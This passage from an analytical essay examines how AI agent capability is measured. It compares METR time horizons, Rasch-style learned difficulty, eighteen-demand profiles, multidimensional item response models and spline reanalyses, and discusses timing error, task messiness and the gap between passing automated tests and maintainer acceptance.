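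*BRIDGE* estimates that the horizon of the best models doubles about every 6 months, close to METR's original estimate of 207 days. Its researchers present this as independent support for METR's trend, but they set their time scale using METR's human times, so the two estimates share any error in those times. Their ranking of models also differs from Epoch AI's, with Claude Opus 4.5 in first place instead of Gemini 3 Pro. They attribute such differences mainly to the mix of benchmarks, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI results will reveal one true scale of difficulty.

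### Do AI systems share one dominant ability?

A single learned scale works well only if AI systems differ mainly in overall capability. Tests of people usually reveal several separate abilities, but AI systems may fit a single scale better because nearly all language models begin by learning to predict text from the internet. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) suggest in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* that this shared training dominates performance on a wide range of tests, even after companies have trained their models further in different ways.

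The test of this idea uses questions from five subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. If one ability dominates, a model that is well ahead in one subject should also be ahead in the other four, whereas the order of the models should change from subject to subject if each subject draws on its own ability. However, a single ability is rather easier to find in an exam, because every question has the same format and no model needs to use tools or recover from a mistake.

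The paper's main purpose is to find faulty questions, such as those with a wrong answer key. Hardy and colleagues look for questions on which success does not go along with success on the rest of the test. Their method ranked known faulty questions well on three AI benchmarks, which would be difficult if results on sound questions did not mostly rise and fall together. But it also worked on two tests of people, so its success isn't evidence that AI systems are unusual in having one dominant ability. The method can also wrongly flag a good question that requires a rarer skill, and removing such questions would make the remaining test appear to measure a single ability.

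A single ability score also describes models from different years better than it describes current rivals. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, so a single ability seems to explain most of the results in any dataset that includes both. The leading agents on CWE-bench are much closer together. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved. Each agent had only four attempts per task, so luck accounts for some of these differences.

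Luck is a less convincing explanation for a difference in consistency. Under the Rasch model, two agents of nearly equal ability should have mixed results, some successes and some failures, on about the same number of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 44. GPT-6 Astra tended to solve a task every time or never, and the Rasch model has no parameter for that tendency. Some researchers therefore give each AI model several ability scores.

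### Tasks that no agent has attempted

The worst problem with learned difficulty is that it can be calculated only for tasks that AI systems have already attempted. The Rasch fit for CWE-bench identifies 66 tasks that are too hard for the best agent, but it can't be used to predict whether a new, 251st task would also be too hard unless the 66 have some visible feature in common. Human time avoids this problem because an expert can estimate it in advance.

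One reply is that a computer can learn which features go with high difficulty. *BRIDGE* cites several attempts. Byrd and Srivastava (2022) predicted difficulty from features of questions and their answers. Truong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict it from a numerical representation of the question's text. Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) had a language model imitate students at different skill levels, graded its answers and used the results to estimate difficulty. All three studies deal with test questions, which are far simpler than a task that takes an agent hours.

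*BRIDGE* also tested whether two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, could estimate how long tasks take humans from the task descriptions alone. On Cybench, the models ranked the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were too close together to distinguish the longer problems from one another. So a description contains some information about length, but these models could not turn it into accurate times. The test does not show whether they could have predicted how difficult the tasks are for AI.

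Human time is a visible feature of a task. The straight line in *BRIDGE* can also be used in reverse, to predict a task's difficulty from an estimated human time. Someone who prefers learned difficulties may therefore still need human time to estimate how difficult a new task is.

The other reply is that an evaluator can estimate a new task's difficulty by running a cheap agent on it. In the CWE-bench results, an attempt cost 4 cents on average for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $1.85 for Claude Opus 5.5, so an evaluator could run DeepSeek 46 times for the price of one Claude attempt. If a middle-tier agent like DeepSeek solves the task half the time, the Rasch model gives a top-tier agent a 68% chance of solving it (sigmoid(0.76)).

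Even a few runs give a useful estimate of a task's difficulty if the agent succeeds about half the time. The standard error is then roughly 2/√n units for n runs, so four runs give an error of 1 unit. At METR's average slope of 0.6, that is like misjudging human time by a factor of about 3, which is comparable to the error in METR researchers' own estimates of human time. Sixteen runs reduce the factor to about 1.8. The runs also reflect whatever makes the task unusually hard or easy for AI, which even a perfect estimate of human time would not capture.

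*BRIDGE* offers some evidence that sparse results are enough to estimate task difficulty. When it deleted half of its results at random and repeated the estimation, the new difficulties had a rank correlation above 0.97 with the old ones. With 70% deleted, the correlation was 0.94. But random deletion leaves most tasks with results from several models, which makes this easier than estimating a new task's difficulty from a few runs by one cheap agent.

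Trial runs also require a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. CWE-bench has automatic checks for each task, which its researchers refined with panels of AI judges and reviewed by hand. A business with a one-off task usually has no comparable checks, and an expert may take longer to check the result than the run itself took. For some tasks, such as negotiating a contract, a realistic trial run may be impossible.

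A cheap agent's results are also least informative about the tasks that matter most for forecasting. An agent with a 5% chance of success on a task will fail all four runs 81% of the time, and one with a 1% chance will do so 96% of the time, so four failures hardly distinguish between the two. All eleven agents failed every attempt at 20 of the CWE-bench tasks. From those failures alone, we can't tell whether next year's models will solve a task or whether it is impossible as written.

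## The case that one number is not enough

Human time and learned difficulty both give each task a single number. Critics object to this on two grounds. Some argue that tasks are hard in several ways, so which of two tasks is harder can depend on the agent. Others accept that scores rank AI models roughly correctly, but deny that the scores measure how much better one model is than another.

### Rating tasks on eighteen demands

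In a well-known test of social understanding, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning, on scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about which conclusions follow from "all A are B, some B are C" might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. A single scale could put both questions at the same level, even though an agent might be good at one and bad at the other.

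They therefore give each task a demand profile, a list of 18 ratings. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension and spatial reasoning, and five are for fields of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, meaning how unlikely it is that the task has appeared in public sources, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Human time is only one of the 18 demands. Ten easy additions that must all be right are harder than one but require no more skill with numbers, so their profile has a higher volume and the same rating for quantitative reasoning.

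A guide for each demand describes every level and gives three example tasks. The language model GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the ratings they agreed on.

The researchers profile AI models on the same scales. To measure one ability, they take the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating, fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, that level was 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences. The model correctly answered 62% of the questions used for this estimate. Repeating the hardest of them 500 times would lower its average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same.

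Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four demands, and a task is rated 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same demands. The system should fail because the task requires a 4 on the second demand and the system has only a 2. If we averaged the numbers, we would compare an ability of 2.25 with a difficulty of 1.25 and wrongly predict success.

Zhou and colleagues predicted results on individual questions with a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two predictors that work from a question's text. One uses a numerical summary of the words, and the other is a small language model trained to predict whether the AI model will succeed. The table gives averages over 15 AI models. Each cell shows the ranking score described earlier, for which 0.5 is no better than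 chance, followed by the calibration error in brackets. The calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1%) | 0.81 (3.2%) | 0.84 (4.3%) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (2.2%) | 0.74 (4.7%) | 0.79 (7.5%) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7%) | 0.48 (11.4%) | 0.69 (12.1%) |

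On familiar tasks, the demand ratings give more accurate probabilities than the trained language model but separate successes from failures no better. The ratings' advantage grows as the questions become less familiar. A model's average score would get 0.5 in every row because it gives every question the same forecast.

The ratings also lose accuracy on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. The score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to their data, which contain few very hard questions and few combinations of demands that occur in more than one benchmark.

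These comparisons show that demand ratings help predict success on new kinds of question. They are weaker evidence that measuring difficulty requires 18 numbers, because none of the predictors in the table uses a single difficulty score, and six of the demands predicted success about as well as the full set. The questions were also text problems, few of which required the repeated interaction and changes of plan that agents' tasks involve.

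### A formula for several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory infers several abilities from AI results, much as the Rasch model infers one. With two abilities, a common version of the formula is:

p = sigmoid(discrimination × (weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ − difficulty))

Each task has its own weights, which show how much it depends on each ability. If the weight on one ability is zero for every task, the formula reduces to the one-ability formula that *BRIDGE* uses. Statisticians call the two-ability formula compensatory because a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

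Some tasks may require both abilities, however. A noncompensatory formula gives the task a separate difficulty for each ability and multiplies the two chances:

p = sigmoid(ability₁ − difficulty₁) × sigmoid(ability₂ − difficulty₂)

The next table applies the formulas to two invented agents. Agent A has a reasoning ability of 3 and a knowledge ability of −1, while agent B has 1 for both. All difficulties are 0 and all discriminations are 1.

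| Type of task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 95% | 73% |
| Knowledge only | 27% | 73% |
| Both, with equal weights of 0.5 (compensatory) | 73% | 73% |
| Both required (noncompensatory) | 26% | 53% |

A formula with only one ability could not describe the first two rows, because it would make one agent at least as good as the other on every task. The last two rows show that how abilities combine also matters. Agent A's strong reasoning fully makes up for its weak knowledge under the compensatory formula, but hardly helps when the task requires both.

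### Evidence for separate abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of these formulas on 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. The study tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models answered directly, reasoned step by step before answering, or worked as agents that kept notes in files.

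A noncompensatory formula with two abilities, where strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in the other, did best on two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. The first ability is working out whether an action is possible and what it would change. The second is working out which situations can be reached at all, and what must happen at some point in every successful plan. Larger models and models that reasoned at length were better at the first but hardly any better at the second. Keeping notes did not raise overall accuracy above that of step-by-step reasoning for seven of the eight models that could use the note-taking system.

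This uneven improvement is better evidence for two abilities than the formula's fit is. If planning were one ability, a change that made models much better at one kind of question should also have helped with the other. A forecast of planning performance in general, based on the questions that improved, would have been too optimistic.

The second ability improved predictions only slightly, though. On results not used in the fitting, the formula correctly predicted success or failure 84.7% of the time with one ability, 86.1% with two, and 86.3% with four.

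The study also provides little evidence about whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Huang and colleagues tested a compensatory formula that adds the abilities together without weights. The sum of two abilities is a single number, so this formula can't make any prediction that a one-ability formula couldn't. It is therefore unsurprising that it did not do much better, and a version with weights might have done well.

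Even when an extra dimension improves predictions, it need not be an ability. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. They added one term to the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = ability + easiness − distance

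The distance is between a model's position and a question's position on a two-dimensional map. A computer chooses the positions so that models are close to the questions they do unexpectedly well on. Suppose two models have the same ability, and ability plus the question's easiness comes to 2. If the question is 0.5 units from the first model and 2 units from the second, the first has an 82% chance of success and the second has a 50% chance.

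Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total. OpenBuddy was better at questions about the order of adjectives, while Smaug was better at logical deduction. Someone choosing between them for a particular kind of work would learn almost nothing from their overall scores.

But many patterns on the map arose because questions with the same correct answer tended to lie close together. Questions from a navigation test formed two clusters, one with the 145 questions whose answer was "No" and one with the 105 whose answer was "Yes". In a separate test on 18 models, this clustering was stronger when the scoring used option labels such as A and B than when it used the text of the options. So models of equal overall ability differ partly because some tend to do better when a particular answer is correct.

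Luo and colleagues estimated how much this tendency contributed to each model's score. Two of the models differed by only 14 correct answers, and removing the tendency's contribution moved their ranks by hundreds of places in opposite directions. Models still had distinct profiles after this correction, so the tendency doesn't explain all the differences between them. Agents' tasks rarely have lettered options, but the result is a reason for caution when researchers find a dimension first and name it afterwards.

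### How much a second ability adds

Principal-component analysis is one way to measure how much a single dimension leaves out. It finds the weighted combination of results on which models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) applied it to results from 65 models on 109,564 questions. The first component accounted for almost 70% of the variation. At most three components accounted for more variation than would be expected from random data.

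In the planning study, the first two components together accounted for 88% of the variation in scores on the eight kinds of question, and each of the others accounted for less than 5%. Zhou and colleagues mention two earlier analyses of language models that reached different counts. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while Ilić and Gignac found only one. Zhou and colleagues consider such counts unstable because they depend on which models and tests the researchers include.

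A first component that explains 70% of the variance supports using a single score, but less strongly than it seems to, because the 65 models ranged from very small ones to large commercial systems. The share would probably be smaller among models of similar ability. But some of the remaining 30% is luck, which extra abilities could not explain.

Krumdick and colleagues also tested their formulas more directly by predicting how models would score on tasks they had not attempted. They fitted the formulas to the full results of 55 models. They estimated the abilities of ten other models from a small number of questions and used those estimates to predict the models' average scores on 112 further tasks. With 16 well-chosen questions, the formula that gives each model several abilities had an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

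With 16 questions, the one-ability formula did about as well as the formula with several abilities. It was better on a reading-comprehension test but much worse on competition mathematics. With 128 questions, the formula with several abilities had a smaller error on every task. The two formulas did almost equally well when the researchers used part of a single benchmark to predict the rest of it. The average error after 16 questions was 5.4 points with one ability and 5.5 with several, and after 128 questions it was 3.4 with either. Extra abilities helped most in predictions across varied tasks, and only once there was enough data to estimate them.

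The first version of Krumdick and colleagues' model had no general ability and often did worse than the one-ability formula when data were scarce. They largely closed this gap by adding a general ability that affects every question and by pulling the estimates towards a one-ability solution, so the improved model still relies on a single measure of general ability.

This kind of prediction is also easier than predicting success on an entirely new task. Although the 112 tasks were new to the ten models, results from the other 55 had already shown how hard each question was and which abilities it drew on. Nearly all the models answered without long reasoning, and most of the questions were short.

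Data are much scarcer for agents. Adding a second ability on CWE-bench would mean estimating another weight for each of the 250 tasks from the results of the same eleven agents. With so few agents, one agent's lucky run could look like a separate ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index can include a model with only four scores, which is enough for a rough overall estimate but not for a profile of separate abilities. METR ran into a similar problem when giving each model its own slope made its predictions worse.

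### An order without distances

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that even if one ability explained every result perfectly, we still wouldn't know how much better one model is than another. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has a unit like that. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but not 50% better. The difference in their ability also isn't necessarily twice the difference between people who score 4 and 3.

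A test score is an imperfect measure of some skill, and that skill may be only loosely related to the capability we care about. For example, a stopwatch measures a footballer's speed very precisely, and faster players are better, all else equal, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. In Lewis's view, scores can still give the right ranking when these connections are loose, but the distances between scores are meaningful only if the connections are almost exact.

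The distances in the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on its formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% and going from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of capability. These gains are equal because Epoch AI uses a logistic curve, but other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same. He is more concerned that people design benchmarks to separate the best models of the day, which could distort the apparent pace of progress.

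Time horizons show how much the choice of unit can matter. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes is more than all earlier progress combined, but it is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's 2 seconds and Opus 4.5. Lewis finds the description in minutes absurd. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so exponential growth in horizons would be steady growth in ability. He admits that this is also a matter of interpretation.

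Demand profiles, too, may have unevenly spaced levels. Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as having a true zero and meaningful ratios, but the levels come from written descriptions. Whether the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5 depends on how well the researchers spaced those descriptions.

However, predicting success doesn't require equal units. If we replaced every horizon and every human time with its logarithm, or with its square, and adjusted the formula to match, each agent's predicted chance of success on each task would stay the same. Lewis's argument is therefore a problem for claims about the size or speed of AI progress, but not for forecasts of which tasks an agent will complete.

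The Rasch model also offers a partial answer, because its unit has a definite meaning. If the model's assumptions hold, one extra unit of ability multiplies an agent's odds of success on every task by about 2.7. Lewis accepts this but replies that the unit measures the odds of answering test questions correctly, and that twice the odds on a mathematics test need not mean twice the mathematical ability. He also accepts that people can sometimes compare gaps without a unit. Most would agree, for example, that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. It could likewise be reasonable to say that one advance in AI was larger than another, even if no one can quantify the difference.

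### Duration and difficulty among people

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), an essay about METR's measure, questions whether time measures difficulty even for people. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be difficult because they require physical labour, extensive calculation, persuading a hostile person or discovering something new, and according to the essay, hours probably cannot measure all of these.

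On METR's logarithmic scale, five years is only about three-quarters of a doubling longer than three years, so according to the success curve the two achievements would be almost equally hard for any given agent. That is no more plausible than the three-fifths comparison, which a logarithmic scale doesn't imply. METR could reply that it measures self-contained software tasks and has never claimed to rank expeditions against theories, but it would then be conceding that human time is comparable only among tasks of a similar kind.

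The essay also proposes that a good measure of AI agents should help explain differences between people. It is hard to see how a time horizon would explain what made Isaac Newton or James Watt exceptional. A reader replied in the comments that this test is too strict, because people and AI systems may have different limits. Working memory predicts much of people's ability to reason, but something else would limit a mind with vastly more working memory. Human time could therefore predict AI success well even if it explained little about human talent. But the reply also weakens the case for human time, because minds with different limits are less likely to find the same tasks hard.

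Another commenter defended time horizons as an empirical regularity, like the smooth improvement of AI models as they grow, which researchers use to make forecasts without a complete theory of why it happens. The essay accepts that a measure can be useful without corresponding to anything fundamental, but questions whether success on simple, automatically graded tasks can be used to predict when very different abilities will arrive. People built canoes before spaceships, and someone who knew this order could have predicted that a society without canoes would not soon reach the Moon. They could not have predicted when anyone would reach it from how fast canoes were improving.

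An ordering like this is enough for some decisions. If an agent regularly fails at simple tasks of one kind, an employer has good reason not to give it harder tasks of that kind. An employer choosing between two agents needs to know which is more likely to succeed at the work, not how far apart they are on a capability scale.

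## How well human time predicts success on software tasks

Human time should predict success best on software, the field for which METR developed the measure. Across METR's whole suite, human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks, both in the agent success rates that Kwa and colleagues measured and in the task difficulties learned in *BRIDGE*.

These figures depend heavily on the range of task lengths, which runs from 1 second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. Human time predicts success better over a wide range than a narrow one, just as age predicts height well across a whole school but poorly within one class. If human time accounts for 81% of the variation over the full range, it would account for about 52% over half of those doublings (5 minutes to 30 hours) and about 21% over a quarter of them (1 to 18 hours). These estimates assume that difficulty rises steadily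 with each doubling and varies by the same amount among tasks of equal length, whatever the length.

The longer tasks also differ in kind from the shorter ones. An early version of GPT-4 succeeded on 98% of SWAA's single-step tasks, 23% of HCAST's tasks and none of RE-Bench's. SWAA's tasks are the shortest, and they also ask only for a choice between options or a short answer. Knowing which suite a task came from, without knowing its length, would therefore be enough to predict a good deal about whether a model succeeds.

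Human time doesn't seem to predict success on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of paid freelance programming jobs. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, doesn't know why.

### A curve in place of a straight line

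The usual time-horizon formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 26 agents on 228 tasks, which METR groups into 79 families of similar tasks. Their simpler model is:

log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log2 human time)

Here f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can rise quickly in one place and slowly in another, but it can never fall. Each agent has its own ability, and all agents share f and the slope. METR had earlier fitted a separate flexible curve to each agent, and those curves predicted no better than the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think their curve predicted better because all the agents share it.

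Their fuller model also gives every task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log2 human time) + family effect + task effect

The family effect measures how much harder or easier a family of tasks is than expected from its human times, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The model also allows for similarity between repeated runs by one agent on the same task.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. In that range, knowing whether a task takes a person 4 minutes or 20 hardly helps predict whether an agent will complete it.

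To test the models on new tasks, Nguyen and Fithian split the families into five groups and predicted the results on each group using models fitted to the other four. They used four scores, including the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Two others measured only whether the 50% and 80% horizons were in the right place. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting large families, and both models beat the straight line in all 12 comparisons. The straight line had a slope shared by all agents, the version that had done best in METR's own tests.

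The twelve comparisons reuse the same predictions, so winning all twelve is weaker evidence than twelve independent wins would be. For most individual agents, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the overall improvement comes from six agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest agents, the curve and the straight line give nearly the same predictions.

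One possible cause of the flat stretch is the way people spend their time on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two tasks with a human time of 12 minutes could therefore contain 3 minutes and 9 minutes of real work. If this overhead varies from task to task, human time partly measures how long the instructions are, which matters little to an AI model. (A constant overhead would have the opposite effect. It would squeeze tasks of very different difficulty into a narrow band of times, which makes the curve steeper.)

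The steep rise just before the flat stretch may also have little to do with task length. It occurs where the SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin, and Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at the same place.

### Two plots for checking a human-time scale

Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots for checking whether human time helps predict how difficult a task is for AI (predictiveness) and whether equal steps in human time correspond to equal steps in difficulty (comparability).

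The time-to-difficulty plot shows each task as a dot, with human time on the horizontal axis and AI difficulty on the vertical axis. The curve f runs through the dots, and a band around it shows their typical spread. A reference line shows how steep the curve would be if human time accounted for half of the variation in difficulty. The line rises 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log human time, because 0.71² is about 0.5. Human time is a good predictor where the curve is at least as steep as this line. METR's suite passes this check as a whole but fails it for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. The suite also fails on comparability, because the curve's steepness changes.

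Tasks in a flat stretch can still differ in difficulty. If the dots there are far apart vertically, something other than length determines which tasks agents can do.

The plot probably understates the spread at both ends. Each dot combines the agents' results with the difficulty the model predicts from the task's length. When nearly all agents solve a task or nearly all fail it, the results give little information about exactly how easy or hard it is, so the dot stays near the curve.

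The other plot shows how agents' predicted chance of success on tasks of a fixed length has changed over time. It has seven curves, one for each human time from 15 seconds to 16 hours, with agents in order of release. Wide gaps between the curves mean that task length strongly affects the chance of success. If some gaps are wide and others narrow, equal ratios of human time don't represent equal steps in difficulty. The curves for 4 and 15 minutes, both within the flat stretch, almost touch.

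METR's published horizons still measure overall ability on the suite very well. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability estimates from their fuller model and compared them with METR's horizons, and the R² was 0.996. Their own horizons, which account for the flat stretch, were further from METR's. So METR's straight-line method goes wrong when it converts ability into minutes for agents in the flat stretch.

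### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

A curve based only on human time predicts the same chance of success for any two tasks that take humans equally long. To measure how much this matters, Nguyen and Fithian checked how often repeated runs of one agent on one task all succeeded or all failed. Under the straight-line model, if runs are independent and the chance of success depends only on human time, this should happen in about 60% of cases. The figure is that high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. In METR's data, it happened in 83% of cases.

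GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours are more striking, because these tasks are close to its horizon, where the outcome should be least certain. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of solving each of these tasks, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of them (2 × 0.5⁶). But it solved about a third of them in every run and failed another third in every run.

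An invented example shows how much difficulty may vary among tasks that take humans the same time. Suppose that, at every length, a third of the tasks are as hard for an agent as typical tasks one-eighth as long, a third are typical, and a third are as hard as typical tasks eight times as long. Within each group, the log-odds of success fall by 1.5 with each doubling of human time.

| Human time of the task | Easy third | Typical third | Hard third | Average |
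|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the horizon | 99% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 2 times the horizon | 95% | 18% | 0.2% | 38% |
| 4 times the horizon | 82% | 5% | 0.1% | 29% |
| 8 times the horizon | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 17% |

If this agent attempted each task at its horizon six times, it would solve 32% of the tasks every time, 32% never and the rest sometimes, much like GPT-5. Its average success rate falls by about 0.5 in log-odds with each doubling of human time, which is close to METR's average slope of 0.6 but a third of the slope within each group. An agent may therefore be far more consistent on any one task than METR's gentle success curves suggest.

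A better difficulty number for each task could capture these differences only if agents share them. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success rate on each task was above or below the rate predicted from the model's time horizon and the task's length. These deviations had an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models, compared with just over 0.7 for the success rates themselves. Some tasks are therefore harder or easier for AI in general than expected from their length, but much of the remaining variation is specific to individual models or due to chance in a small number of runs.

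### How much of the spread is timing error

Some of the spread comes from errors in METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timed result, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, the statistician Alexander Barry puts one standard deviation of error in a task's human time at a factor of about 2.2 if the time comes from a single timed attempt, and about 2.9 if it is an estimate. This implies a factor of about 1.7 for the average of two successful attempts.

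The spread in the invented example has a standard deviation of about 2.4 doublings, or a factor of 5.5. If 29% of the human times are estimates and each of the others is the average of two attempts, timing error would produce slightly less than a fifth of the variance. Even if every human time were an estimate, the share would be under 40%. This rough calculation suggests that better timing would leave most of the spread in place.

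An error in a task's human time also affects every agent in the same direction. If METR records 30 minutes for a task that really takes 2 hours, all agents will appear to do worse than expected on it. Timing errors can therefore explain part of the 0.38 correlation between models, but they can't explain why one agent does better than expected on a task and another does worse.

### Messiness

Kwa and colleagues' 16 messiness factors are the best-developed attempt to explain the real part of the spread. Two contractors and a researcher marked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for the presence or absence of every factor and added up the marks. The factors include:

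- a limited resource that the agent can use up, such as a fixed number of guesses;
- mistakes that the agent can't undo;
- an opponent that exploits weak play;
- no way for the agent to check its answer before submitting it.

Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. A task with a score of 6 would thus have a success rate about 32 points lower than an equally long task with a score of 2. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success rates that length left unexplained (R² = 0.25).

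Kwa and colleagues warn that they probably exaggerated this effect by picking factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, which could also make the link less useful for later models. Human times for messy tasks may also be too short, because METR averages only successful attempts, so a task on which most people get stuck can look shorter than it is.

METR's tasks are much tidier than most professional work. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A success curve fitted to METR's tasks may therefore be far too optimistic about work that messy, and the suite has no tasks messy enough to measure the error.

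More mess doesn't always make a task harder for an agent. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and removed a hint about which report to search. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes. At a slope of 0.6, that increase should have cut the success rate of OpenAI's o1 from 34% to about 21%, but the rate rose to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", while the file was called "ARA report", so the model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more widely. This is only one task, but it shows that a detail people hardly notice can affect an agent more than a doubling of human time.

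### Passing the tests and finishing the job

An agent's success also depends on how strictly its work is judged. METR's suite scores work automatically, which for programming usually means running tests on the code. METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) compared this scoring with a review of the whole work. A trial had puzzled METR because experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, even though many of their tasks took about an hour, which was also the approximate time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

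METR gave an agent based on that model 18 real requests for changes to two large open-source projects. The people who maintain the code had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the same work. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). The usual formula gives 44% for a horizon of 1 hour and a slope of 0.6, so human time predicted the test results well.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions in full, and none was usable as it stood. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job.

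METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger and better-controlled study. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a shared program, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models to solve 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones. METR divided each model's approval rate by this 68%, so a model with 34% approval gets a score of 50%.

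Even with this allowance, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automatic tests did. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they broke something else or did not solve the problem. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review.

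The choice of scoring can greatly change an agent's horizon. Suppose an agent passes the tests on half of all 2-hour tasks, and reviewers accept half of the solutions that pass. Its success rate on these tasks is then 25%, and if the slope stays at 0.6, its horizon falls from 2 hours to about 34 minutes. Human time could still predict which tasks are harder if reviewers are equally strict at every task length. But reviewers have more to object to in longer work, so the gap between passing the tests and being accepted by reviewers could well grow with length.

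### How far modelling choices move the results

Barry's note also measures how much a horizon depends on the analyst's choices. Most of its examples are about Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon depended most on assumptions.

Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most lowered the 50% horizon. Capping human times at 8 hours, in case METR had overestimated the times for the longest tasks, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

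Correcting for timing error made a larger difference. Nobody can remove the errors from the data, so Barry added more random errors, measured how the horizon changed as the errors grew, and extended that trend back to zero error. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With three other success curves, the corrected horizon was between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so the choice of curve mattered much less after the correction. The correction is very uncertain, and Barry can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

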